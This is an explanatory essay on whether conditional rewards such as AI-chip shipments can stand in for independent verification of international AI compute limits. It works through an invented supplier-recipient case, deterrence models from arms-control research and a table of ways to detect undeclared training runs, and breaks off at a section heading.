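# Can conditional funding replace independent verification in AI agreements?

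## What does an independent verifier do, and which of its jobs could funding take over?

Conditional funding is money, goods or access that a party receives only while it meets stated terms. Governments attach such terms to aid, fuel and trade, and some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would attach them to AI chips and cloud computing. Agreements on dangerous technologies often rely instead on an independent verifier, a body that checks compliance and is neither a party to the agreement nor its funder. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Inspections take years to negotiate and inspectors are unwelcome in sensitive places, which raises the question of whether a reward that stops after a breach could make them unnecessary. The answer depends on what inspectors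 do, which an invented example can illustrate.

A state that makes advanced AI chips (the supplier) agrees to ship 5,000 of them every quarter to a state that makes none (the recipient). In return, the recipient promises that nobody on its territory will use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. If the recipient breaks the limit, the supplier may stop shipping. In the second year, the supplier's satellites photograph new cooling equipment at a data centre in the recipient's north, and an informant reports that the building has drawn full power for five months.

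So far the supplier's analysts have only done monitoring, which means gathering information about what a party does, whoever gathers it. They have used national technical means, a state's own ways of watching another without its cooperation. The recipient has declared that the building serves a chatbot to paying customers. The analysts move on to verification when they compare this declaration with the photographs and the informant's report and conclude that a forbidden run is more likely than not. Verification means judging from monitoring and declarations whether a party has kept its commitments. The analysts' conclusion binds nobody. A minister has to decide whether a breach has occurred, and on the same evidence she may decide that none has, because the informant has been wrong before or because a quarrel that month would upset a trade deal. Enforcement begins only when the supplier withholds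 the next 5,000 chips. Strictly speaking, enforcement means imposing consequences that outweigh what a party gains from a breach. If the forbidden model is worth more to the recipient than the missing chips, withholding them punishes the recipient but doesn't enforce the limit.

Not all writers divide these jobs the same way. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes reporting and monitoring in verification, and treats enforcement as a separate need of an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also separates verification from enforcement, and from benefit-sharing, which would include the supplier's chips. When asking what funding could take over, it helps to separate monitoring from verification too, because a funder may have plenty of information but no agreed way to judge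 it, or may have agreed standards and too little information to apply them.

### Why the limit counts operations

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute, which is the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run the models. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, often without leaving a trace, but chips have to be made, shipped and powered. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for starting with compute. Frontier developers need it, and the amount they use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Outsiders can detect large installations and measure their capabilities. Few companies control the supply, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Suppliers can also exclude buyers, which matters most for conditional funding because a state can only use as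 a reward something it can also withhold.

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which an agreement's rules apply. It usually applies to training, the first phase in a model's life, rather than fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the model's behaviour, or inference, in which people use it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), for example, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training. Thresholds are attractive because they turn a vague aim (no dangerous models) into a claim that someone can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses this conversion at length.

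Suppose the recipient in the invented case has received 20,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and take about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a year is long enough for two and a half forbidden runs. If the recipient can show that permitted work took up a little over 60 per cent of the year's chip time, too little remains for even one. Scher and Thiergart describe this kind of check as compute accounting. It covers only the chips that the checker knows about, and it leaves open whether two permitted runs in different cities were really halves of one forbidden run. Harack and colleagues take that possibility seriously because developers can now train a single model across several data centres.

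The threshold is also an imperfect measure of the risk that concerns the supplier. Scher and Thiergart write that the size of a training run is "sometimes" a proxy for risk. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, and recent reasoning models do more of their computing during inference. The recipient could therefore stay under 10²⁶ operations and still end up with a model that the supplier would have paid to prevent. No verifier could correct this, because its job is to check the commitment that the parties wrote down.

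### Four jobs

Harack and colleagues give verification three purposes. It detects non-compliance, deters parties that expect to be caught, and builds confidence by letting compliant parties show that they comply. Deterrence results from detection together with a penalty, so it is better not to count it as a separate job. That leaves detecting breaches and reassuring the parties that comply. The chip case suggests two more jobs, for a total of four, that matter once a breach is suspected: attributing it to whoever is responsible and giving grounds for a response that others accept.

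The two halves of the bargain differ most in how easily a breach can be detected. The supplier knows how many chips it has shipped, and the recipient can count them on arrival. Harack and colleagues call such transfers trivially verifiable, with the caveat that the sender might have tampered with the chips. The recipient's claim that something did not happen anywhere on its territory needs far more evidence. The supplier can't find out whether that claim is true by threatening to stop shipments. The threat affects the recipient's choice only through the detection probability, the chance that somebody discovers a breach within a given period. If that chance is close to zero, the recipient can use the chips for the training run it promised not to carry out. The supplier can make access to data centres one of the terms, but somebody still has to carry out the inspection.

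Attribution can be difficult in the chip case because the busy data centre may belong to the recipient's army, to a private company that has lied to its own government, or to a landlord who rents machines to foreign customers. Harack and colleagues compare open war, in which the victim knows its attacker and can strike back, with cyberattacks, in which the victim often does not know and the threat of punishment loses its force. The terms of funding can do part of a verifier's work here. The supplier can make the recipient's government answerable for every run on the supplied chips, and then does not need to find out who ordered it. But this rule will sometimes punish a government that was itself deceived. It also would not settle responsibility for a run on other machines. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can get around controls based on hardware location by renting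 capacity in another jurisdiction, and such a run might involve none of the supplier's chips.

A recipient that has kept its promise wants to be able to prove it, both to keep the chips coming and to calm neighbours who worry about what it is building. Continued shipments reassure those neighbours somewhat, but the neighbours cannot tell whether the supplier is satisfied with the recipient's conduct or is sending chips in return for something unrelated, such as an air base. An independent verifier's published findings would be more useful to them. But inspection can also harm an honest recipient, because an inspection that can reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they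 learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. A reward that required no inspection would spare the recipient this exposure, which is probably the best argument for trying to do without a verifier.

Conditional funding has an advantage in responding to a breach, because the supplier can withhold its own chips without anyone's permission, even on a suspicion that would not persuade a council of states. But the recipient loses little if another exporter fills the gap. To prevent this, the supplier must convince that exporter that a breach took place, and its word may not be enough, because it is a party to the dispute and might prefer to sell the chips elsewhere. A finding from a body with no stake in the matter would be more convincing, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that a third party all sides trust may be hard to find, and sees this as a reason to build checks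 into the hardware. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes Australia as that third party, arguing that AI arms control will fail if nobody has the means to check commitments.

### Who checks, if not an outsider

Conditional funding directly provides a response to a breach, but the information and judgement that trigger the response must come from elsewhere. The recipient might provide them through self-certification, a formal statement that it has met the terms of its funding. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight. The supplier might instead rely on its satellites and spies, on devices attached to the chips, or on employees who disclose information. "Funding instead of a verifier" can describe three quite different arrangements, depending on who judges whether a breach has occurred.

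Under one arrangement, the funder that holds the reward also does the checking. The supplier sends its own engineers to the data centres, or studies its own satellite images, and ships or withholds chips according to what it finds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a scheme of this type in which a developer gives notice before it trains a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the compute confirms the notice before granting access.

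The parties can also check each other. This suits an agreement in which both sides accept a limit, since each state is then both what Harack and colleagues call a Prover, which tries to show that it complies, and a Verifier, which assesses whether the other does. The checking may not require cooperation. For example, the naval agreements of the early twentieth century had no inspection procedures, because governments thought it impossible to hide a fleet under construction.

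The remaining possibility is that nobody checks, and the chips keep arriving until a breach comes to light by accident or the recipient admits to one. This is the only arrangement in which funding fully replaces verification. If the funder checks or the parties check each other, verification continues, but the people doing it have an interest in the result. This distinction affects how to interpret the historical record. If an aid agreement held up well while the donor's staff visited every site each month, its success would be evidence for inspection by donors, but very little evidence of what the money would have achieved alone.

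Some agreements, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, have no verification protocol. Harack and colleagues explain the Convention's lack of one partly by the great powers' belief that secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. They expect states to worry more about violations of AI agreements if those states come to see AI as strategically decisive. Existing institutions that combine rewards with checking also give little support to the idea that funding could fully replace verification. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons encourage states to take part by supporting peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry. Both organisations also carry out inspections. In the nuclear case, the rewards seem to have depended on verification, since Harack and colleagues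 credit IAEA safeguards with making civilian transfers easier by assuring suppliers that recipients would not use the technology for weapons.

### Agreements between whom

The chip case concerns two states, which is the hardest setting because no court has authority over them, the data centres may hold military secrets, and a cheat can draw on a government's resources. Scher and Thiergart design their methods against such an opponent, but add that many of them would also work for domestic regulation.

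In an agreement between a state and a developer, the government can pass laws, demand documents and take the company to court, and it may also be the company's customer. It can enlist other firms to do the checking, as governments already do when they require banks to confirm their clients' identities. The United States has so far preferred a lighter method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary regime, which the president ordered in June, for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. Developers that make agreements with each other lack these powers. They are competitors with trade secrets to protect, and they don't normally pay each other, so a conditional reward would have to come from outside, for instance from a cloud company or a government.

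None of the main AI agreements in place in early December 2026 has binding inspection. Six American companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December under a voluntary White House accord (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A French-led declaration on sharing warnings of serious incidents is non-binding, as its critics complain (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). An international oversight body is so far only a possibility, which the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission raised in a September call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

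## How large must a reward be when cheating may go unseen?

Even without inspectors, the supplier in the chip case will discover some breaches, through satellites, informants or luck. The fewer it discovers, the more it has to offer. The simplest way to see why is to look at a single decision, in which the recipient either keeps its promise or trains the forbidden model. Let R be the value to the recipient of the chips that stop arriving if the supplier discovers a breach, and L any further penalty, such as a trade sanction. G is the gain from cheating and p is the detection probability. A recipient that complies keeps R. A recipient that cheats gains G, keeps R with probability 1 − p, and suffers L with probability p. Complying is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ G + (1 − p) × R − p × L, which simplifies to

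p × (R + L) ≥ G.

Suppose the forbidden model is worth 10 units to the recipient and the supplier's only threat is to stop the chips, so L is zero. The reward must then be worth at least 20 if the supplier discovers half of all breaches, and at least 200 if it discovers one in twenty. If it discovers none, p is zero, so the left side is zero for any R and no reward is large enough.

In this rule, p is the probability of detecting the method of cheating that the recipient would choose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational cheat picks the part of a verification regime where it is least likely to be caught, so the whole regime's detection probability is roughly that of its weakest part. If the supplier would notice 90 per cent of forbidden runs on its own chips but only 5 per cent of those on smuggled ones, the reward must be 200 rather than 11. Knowing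 p is also not enough, because deterrence depends on the response to detected cheating as well. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, analyses detection but does not specify what response would deter a violation.

A very large L is probably not a full substitute for detection, because a state can be made to forfeit only so much. *Crime and Punishment*, an essay on the economics of law enforcement, sets out to explain spending on catching offenders and the severity of punishment together, and more of one can apparently make up for less of the other. In the extreme case, an authority would almost never check but would threaten ruin, which would cost little if nobody cheated. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* cites an economist's advice to "hang tax evaders with probability zero", and contrasts it with overwhelming evidence that companies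 spend heavily on monitoring their staff. The article considers limits on bonds, which are deposits that an employee would forfeit for stealing. States face similar limits. No court can collect a ruinous fine from a sovereign government, and a government is unlikely to hand over a deposit worth more than the agreement.

### A deal that lasts

Chips arrive every quarter, and a recipient that fails to build the forbidden model in one quarter can try again in the next. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyses a repeated bargain between two states. In each period, one state offers a division of some disputed benefits, and the other accepts or refuses it and then decides whether to arm in secret. The analysis applies to chips if the supplier makes the offers, the recipient may try to train the forbidden model, and each period lasts a quarter.

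Their Proposition 2 gives the condition for a "closed" deal, one in which the recipient admits no inspectors and the supplier relies on its own intelligence. Such a deal is possible if and only if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ −k + δ × λ × P.

The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of payoff next period. An attempt to cheat costs the recipient k and succeeds with probability λ in each period. If it fails, the supplier detects it with probability τ. The prize, P, is shorthand for the difference between two payoffs in the original model: what the recipient could get from a conflict after a successful attempt, minus what it would get if the supplier caught and punished it. The surplus, S, is the value the deal creates for both sides together, compared with having no deal.

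The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the discounted prize times the chance of winning it, minus the cost of trying. The left side is what the cheat puts at risk. The cheat loses the surplus if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then learns of it, or if the attempt fails and the supplier detects it. The sum in square brackets therefore takes the place of p in the one-period rule, and the surplus takes the place of the reward.

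With a discount factor of 0.95 per quarter, disputed benefits worth 1 each quarter forever are worth 20 today. Suppose a conflict would leave the supplier with 14 and the recipient with 2, and destroy the other 4. A deal that avoids the conflict then has a surplus of 4. A recipient that already had the forbidden model could get 12 from a conflict instead of 2, so the prize for cheating is 10. Suppose also that an attempt to get the model costs 0.2.

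If an attempt succeeds with chance 0.1 a quarter, the temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.2, or 0.75. The expected loss is 0.95 × 4 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.38 + 3.42τ. The supplier must therefore detect failed attempts with a probability of at least about 0.11 a quarter. If the chance of success is 0.3, the temptation rises to 2.65 and the required detection probability to about 0.57. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a technically proficient state needs closer watching for nuclear weapons because its secret programme would succeed sooner. Chips are an awkward reward because shipments that make the deal more valuable to the recipient may also shorten the forbidden training run.

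A detection probability of 0.11 seems low, and it does not mean that most cheats would fail. A recipient that tried to cheat every quarter against its own interest, with a 0.1 chance of success each time, would have about an even chance of succeeding before the supplier detected it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a similar result in a model of two rival powers that agree to pause frontier AI. In his example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival does not answer in time, and 1.0 from the open race that follows a timely discovery. A 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that would accept no more than a 10 per cent chance of a successful breakout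 needs a 90 per cent chance of timely discovery, whatever the incentives are. Gan's payoffs are illustrative, and he states that no evidence guides the values of survival and strategic control behind them.

How quickly the other side can respond also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if the parties could verify compliance almost in real time, a cheater would have to complete its decisive action extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a faster response lowers λ, the chance that cheating succeeds before the other side can react. Gan shows how this chance can rise during a pause. Computing capacity keeps growing while AI capabilities stand still, so a secret programme launched later catches up faster. In his example, the weaker country needs 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start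 of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years of full compliance, and the rate of discovery needed to deter it roughly doubles. A reward and a monitoring effort that are sufficient when the parties sign may therefore become too small even if nobody cheats.

### When success stays secret

If the surplus rises from 4 to 8 in the earlier case where an attempt succeeds with chance 0.1, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.1 × 8, or 0.76, even when no failed attempts are detected. This just exceeds the temptation of 0.75, so the condition holds at τ = 0 and the supplier needs no monitoring. This seems to contradict the one-period rule, under which no reward works at zero detection.

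The difference comes from Coe and Vaynman's assumption that successful arming becomes common knowledge at once. They justify this by arguing that a newly armed state must credibly reveal its power if it wants to bargain for better terms. In their model, a state that arms successfully therefore always loses the reward, even if the other side has no spies or satellites, and monitoring is needed only to catch failed attempts.

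The surplus of 8 satisfies the inequality but does not fit the rest of the model with these numbers. The surplus is whatever the two sides would lose without a deal. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the absence of a deal leads to conflict only if the supplier prefers fighting to living with the recipient's attempts. The supplier would not start a conflict that destroyed 8 out of 20, so avoiding that loss cannot be counted as a benefit of the deal. The appendix's conditions imply a maximum surplus of about 6.6, and at that level the supplier still needs a detection probability of about 0.02. If each attempt to cheat costs 0.5 instead of 0.2, a surplus of 5 is enough without monitoring, and the full model allows a surplus of that size.

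A secretly trained AI system may not reveal itself as a new weapon would. The following change to the model is the author's variation and not a result of Coe and Vaynman's. Suppose the recipient can enjoy the prize of 10 in secret, on top of the chips that keep arriving, and that the supplier learns of an attempt only by detecting it in the quarter in which it takes place. Detection has the same probability τ whether the attempt succeeds or fails, and it ends the deal, but the recipient keeps what it has built. The condition becomes

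δ × τ × S ≥ −k + δ × λ × P.

The left side no longer includes λ because a recipient that succeeds now keeps its reward. At τ = 0 the left side is zero for every surplus S, while the temptation remains 0.75, so the recipient cheats whether S is 8 or 8,000. Only a change to the right side could then deter it, such as raising the cost of an attempt above 0.95, the discounted value of a one-in-ten chance at the prize.

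| Chance of success per quarter | Surplus | Detection needed if success becomes known at once | Detection needed if success stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 8 | none | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

There is a serious argument that a large enough reward can deter cheating even when it would go unseen. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) studies deals in which one state buys out another's nuclear programme. In an earlier blog post, Spaniel explains why such deals can hold even if the buyer cannot observe whether the other state is building weapons. Having weapons would get the other state a better settlement. If the buyer offers that settlement in advance, the other state gains nothing by building weapons and would have to pay for them. The buyer can even offer slightly less, because the other state saves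 the cost of building.

Spaniel's argument and the variation make different assumptions about the prize. His rising state wants weapons for the concessions they bring, and the other side can grant those concessions without the weapons being built. This could describe a government that wants a powerful AI model for prestige or as a bargaining chip. It would have to reveal the model to get these benefits, and it would have little reason to train one if a supplier offered equivalent benefits in advance. The argument is much weaker for a government that wants to find flaws in its rivals' software or speed up its weapons research. It could do both in secret while still collecting the reward, and few suppliers would offer equivalent benefits. In practice, a recipient might want a model for both open and secret uses, and the supplier would probably not know which mattered more.

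### What the funder can afford

The required reward may also exceed what the bargain is worth to the supplier. Suppose the supplier values the absence of a forbidden model at 50, and the recipient would gain 10 from cheating and face no penalty beyond losing the reward. If the supplier detects one breach in twenty, the one-period rule requires a reward of 200, and the supplier would rather let the recipient train the model. A sufficient reward is worth paying only if the supplier detects at least a fifth of breaches, since 10 divided by 0.2 is 50.

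Coe and Vaynman build this limit into the surplus. In the example above, conflict would give the supplier 14 out of 20, so it can't credibly promise the recipient more than 6. If it promised more, it would later gain by breaking the promise, and the recipient can foresee this before signing. Spaniel's advance payment has the same limit. If an attempt costs 0.2 and has a 0.1 chance of success, an offer that deterred cheating without monitoring would have to leave the recipient about 9.9. The supplier would keep 10.1 and would prefer conflict. Spaniel acknowledges that his solution fails if the buyer would keep less than it expects from war.

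Spaniel also argues that inspections make a weapon more expensive to build, an effect that has little to do with gathering information. Inspectors effectively rule out the cheapest sites, which are the likeliest places to build one. A state that still wants the weapon has to build it somewhere more expensive, so a smaller reward is enough to buy it off. An inspector in every large data centre might have this effect on AI, by forcing a cheat to scatter its chips across small and inefficient sites. Debs and Monteiro, whose theory of the Iraq War Spaniel was criticising, replied that inspections in their own model prevent arming by providing information, but they agreed that the effect on cost was worth studying.

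The parties will not spend more on monitoring than they gain from cooperating. Coe and Vaynman regard the budgetary cost of monitoring as usually negligible beside the costs of arming and war, but in Gan's model it can determine whether the parties can sustain cooperation. Each country in the model gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing, so it will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, the parties can sustain cooperation in reviews up to month 18.9 of the pause. After that, they could still deter cheating, but doing so would cost more than it is worth to them. If monitoring costs twice as much, they can't sustain cooperation at all. Gan chose the cost for illustration, so the dates are not predictions about a real treaty. But his result shows that a larger budget for detection won't necessarily save an agreement that creates little value.

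All these calculations assume that the funder really does stop paying after it detects a breach, which cannot be taken for granted.

### False alarms

The supplier can also wrongly suspect an honest recipient. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), which studies models of an inspector trying to catch a rule-breaker, distinguishes false alarms against people who acted legally from failures to detect people who broke the law. In the chip case, the supplier raises a false alarm if it mistakes an ordinary chatbot service's cooling equipment for evidence of a forbidden run.

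Let f be the probability that an honest recipient sets off an alarm and loses the reward. Honesty no longer protects it fully, so the one-period rule becomes

(p − f) × (R + L) ≥ G.

If cheating brings a gain of 10, the only penalty is losing the reward, and the detection probability is 0.5, then a false-alarm probability of 0.1 raises the required reward from 20 to 25. With a detection probability of 0.05 and a false-alarm probability of 0.04, the required reward rises from 200 to 1,000. A funder with poor intelligence can always detect more breaches by acting on weaker evidence, but the incentive to comply doesn't improve if this raises the false-alarm probability as much as the detection probability.

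False alarms can also keep an honest recipient from joining. Suppose a recipient outside the agreement gets no reward but could train the forbidden model openly on chips from elsewhere and keep the gain of 10. The supplier offers a reward of 12 and threatens a further penalty of 100. Without false alarms, the recipient joins, and a detection probability of 0.09 is enough to keep it honest. With a false-alarm probability of 0.1, honest membership is worth only 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 100 = 0.8, which is less than the 10 available outside, so the heavy penalty meant to make up for poor detection keeps out a recipient that intended to comply.

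Conditional funding has an advantage over punishment here. If the only sanction is to withhold the reward, a falsely accused recipient loses the reward but owes nothing. L is then zero, so any reward large enough to keep the recipient honest is also large enough to make it join. The disadvantage is that the funder must pay the reward whenever the recipient complies, while threatening a penalty costs it little.

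Coe and Vaynman's model has no false alarms. They note that a modest probability of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, though a higher one would make a deal harder to sustain. False alarms can still change the numbers a lot. In the case with a surplus of 4 and a 0.1 chance of success, suppose an honest recipient has a 5 per cent chance each quarter of setting off an alarm that ends the deal for good. The deal's expected surplus falls to about 2, because the deal will probably collapse long before its benefits run out. The required detection probability rises from 0.11 to about 0.37. A rule that suspended shipments for one quarter and then allowed a hearing would harm an honest recipient less, but a cheat would also have less to lose.

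### When inspection defeats a deal

Inspections are the obvious way to raise a low probability of detection. Coe and Vaynman show that in their model, if inspections reveal only whether a state complies, some level of access will always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, and detection never has to be perfect. They attribute the rarity of arms control agreements to the transparency-security trade-off.

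The paper's Proposition 3 covers "open" deals, in which the recipient admits inspectors. One of its two conditions is the condition for a closed deal, adjusted for the higher detection probability that inspection provides and for what the supplier has learned. Suppose inspection of the recipient's data centres would raise the supplier's payoff from a conflict from 14 to 16 and lower the recipient's from 2 to 1. The surplus, which is the value a conflict would destroy, would shrink to 3, while the prize, measured in the model from the punished state's payoff, would grow to 11. At a 0.1 chance of success, the supplier would need a detection probability of about 0.22, twice what it needed before. Inspection helps only if it raises the detection probability by more than it raises the probability required.

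The other condition concerns two ways of walking out. The supplier could use what the inspectors have learned and start a conflict while the recipient is still exposed. The recipient could expel the inspectors and then try to build the forbidden system openly. A deal has to give each side at least as much as its own way out, and the total cannot exceed the 20 available:

1 + δ × W − k + δ × [λ × A + (1 − λ) × V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

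W is the supplier's payoff from a conflict while inspectors have access, A is the recipient's payoff from a conflict after a successful attempt, and V is what the recipient gets without a deal if its attempt fails. The 1 at the start is the current quarter's benefit, which the parties have already divided by the time the recipient decides whether to walk out. With A at 12 and V at 2, the condition holds when W is at most about 17.2. If inspection would raise the supplier's payoff from a conflict above that, no deal with such inspection is possible, even if inspectors would detect every attempt.

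Coe and Vaynman explain Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors in these terms. They write that he had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but that the office that concealed them also ran his personal security while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Spaniel, however, argues that by the last weeks before the 2003 invasion Saddam had opened up to inspectors and Washington ignored it, so imperfect information cannot explain the war. Debs and Monteiro answer that the chief inspector's reports remained ambiguous until the invasion, and that the United States also doubted it could detect future attempts to build weapons. The earlier years of obstruction fit the theory well whichever account of 2003 is right.

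Democracies have refused inspection for similar reasons. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how little war material it had and made its guarantee to protect France look worthless. The agreements of that period limited warships, which states could count from outside. Under the SALT I agreement of 1972, states could likewise count missile silos by satellite.

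The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors must see and what else is in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which involves a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into bombs, which might require access to many military bases. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial superintelligence, cites related work by Vaynman and Volpe. Verification needs more access when a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, and that access reveals more when the technology is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but considers limits on developing superintelligence more feasible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that critics of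 arms control commonly fear it will expose vulnerabilities. It also warns that agreements on military AI may bring limited security benefits without credible verification.

Better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but later realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. At one Soviet production plant, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Both sides understood that some violations could go undetected, but the chance of detection was high enough for a deal. A comparable device for AI would confirm that a data centre had stayed below its training limit without revealing anything about the model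 or its owner.

An independent verifier could in principle do the same by seeing everything and reporting only whether the recipient complies. Coe and Vaynman name this as one way to avoid the trade-off, if both sides trust the verifier to report honestly and keep everything else secret. The inspectors in Iraq belonged to a United Nations commission, but the United States reportedly penetrated it to gather intelligence for itself.

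## How much of AI development can be seen without inspectors?

The naval treaties that the great powers signed in Washington and London between the world wars capped the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships. They limited naval competition until the mid-1930s without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to how hard the ships were to hide. A battleship was enormous, shipyards built it in the open, and it took years to finish, so spies and journalists had time to report it before it could fight. The British Admiralty thought inspection unnecessary for counting ships or measuring guns. Outsiders could miss a ship slightly over its permitted tonnage, but governments tolerated this because a small excess mattered little and a large one would be obvious.

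The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and France could draft skilled mechanics into its air force from civilian trades. An observer could have counted every aircraft in a country without knowing how many would carry bombs in a war. AI has something in common with both navies and air forces. A very large data centre is about as conspicuous as a battleship, but its chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and the building looks much the same either way.

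Better sensors can make an agreement possible. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the similar SALT I talks, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to improved satellites. Satellites could count missiles in silos but could not reliably follow the mobile launchers of the 1980s, which moved at night, so the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors. An agreement can also protect outside observation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) points out that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START authorise national technical means, such as satellites, and forbid each side to interfere with the other's. A funder could set a similar condition, for example that hiding a data centre's cooling equipment is a breach in itself.

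After the 1991 Gulf War, outside observation was too weak to show whether Iraq had given up its banned weapons programmes. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States before the war, and it concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Investigators learned of the concealed work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. American intelligence concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, but Coe and Vaynman report that these conclusions rested almost entirely on presumption. The lack of direct evidence did not reassure analysts, because Iraq was known to be good at hiding things. Inspectors could have settled the question, but they would have had to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work and were also where he lived. Iraq got little credit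 for suspending its programmes because nobody outside could confirm it, and a reward conditional on suspension would have had the same problem.

### Ten ways to look for a breach

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, grouped by the cooperation they require. A state can use national technical means alone. Access-dependent methods require the suspected state to let inspectors in, and hardware-dependent methods require agreed rules for how manufacturers make chips. The table combines the two hardware-dependent methods. The table's evasions come from the paper, but its timings are rough inferences from what each method observes.

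| Method | Cooperation needed | Breach it could reveal | How soon | How a cheat might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | None | Undeclared data centre or chip factory | During construction, or once it gives off heat | Building underground, hiding the cooling |
| Energy monitoring | None if spies obtain grid data | Undeclared data centre, perhaps a very large run | Once the chips draw power | Masking the load, building inside a power plant |
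| Customs data | None | Unexplained chip imports | Before the chips are in use | Making chips at home, using older ones |
| Financial intelligence | None | Unexplained purchases | At payment | Shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | None | Either kind | At any stage, or never | Secrecy, small teams |
| Data-centre inspections | Access | Too many chips, or a forbidden run if the chips keep logs | At the next visit | Hidden hardware, doctored logs |
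| Chip-factory inspections | Access | Undeclared or non-compliant chips | Before the chips reach a data centre | Hidden production |
| Developer inspections | Access | Unapproved code, missing safety tests | At the next visit | Hidden code, work in an unregistered organisation |
| Chip tracking and reporting | Hardware rules | Moved chips or forbidden workloads | Almost at once | Tampering, false locations |

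A funder without inspectors or special chips has only the first five. The most obvious is satellite imagery, which works better on larger sites. Researchers often measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on such a small building. A site of 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from that one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the threshold also assumes that nobody is hiding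 the site, and *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it describes the upper end as difficult to hide.

This blind spot matters more if the parties choose a lower limit. In the invented chip case, 10,000 chips need about 290 days to reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations, and 1,000 chips need about eight years. To exceed it secretly, a recipient would have to hide a fairly large site for most of a year, or a small one for so long that the resulting model would no longer be worth having. But the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares set limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, and 1,000 chips reach the lowest in 29 days. Satellite monitoring that could work fairly well for a high limit would therefore miss many breaches of a low one.

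Electricity records can support the satellite images but are seldom conclusive alone. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of up to 500 megawatts. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Analysts could examine that many sites individually, but not the millions of commercial customers that draw a hundredth as much power.

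### Following the chips

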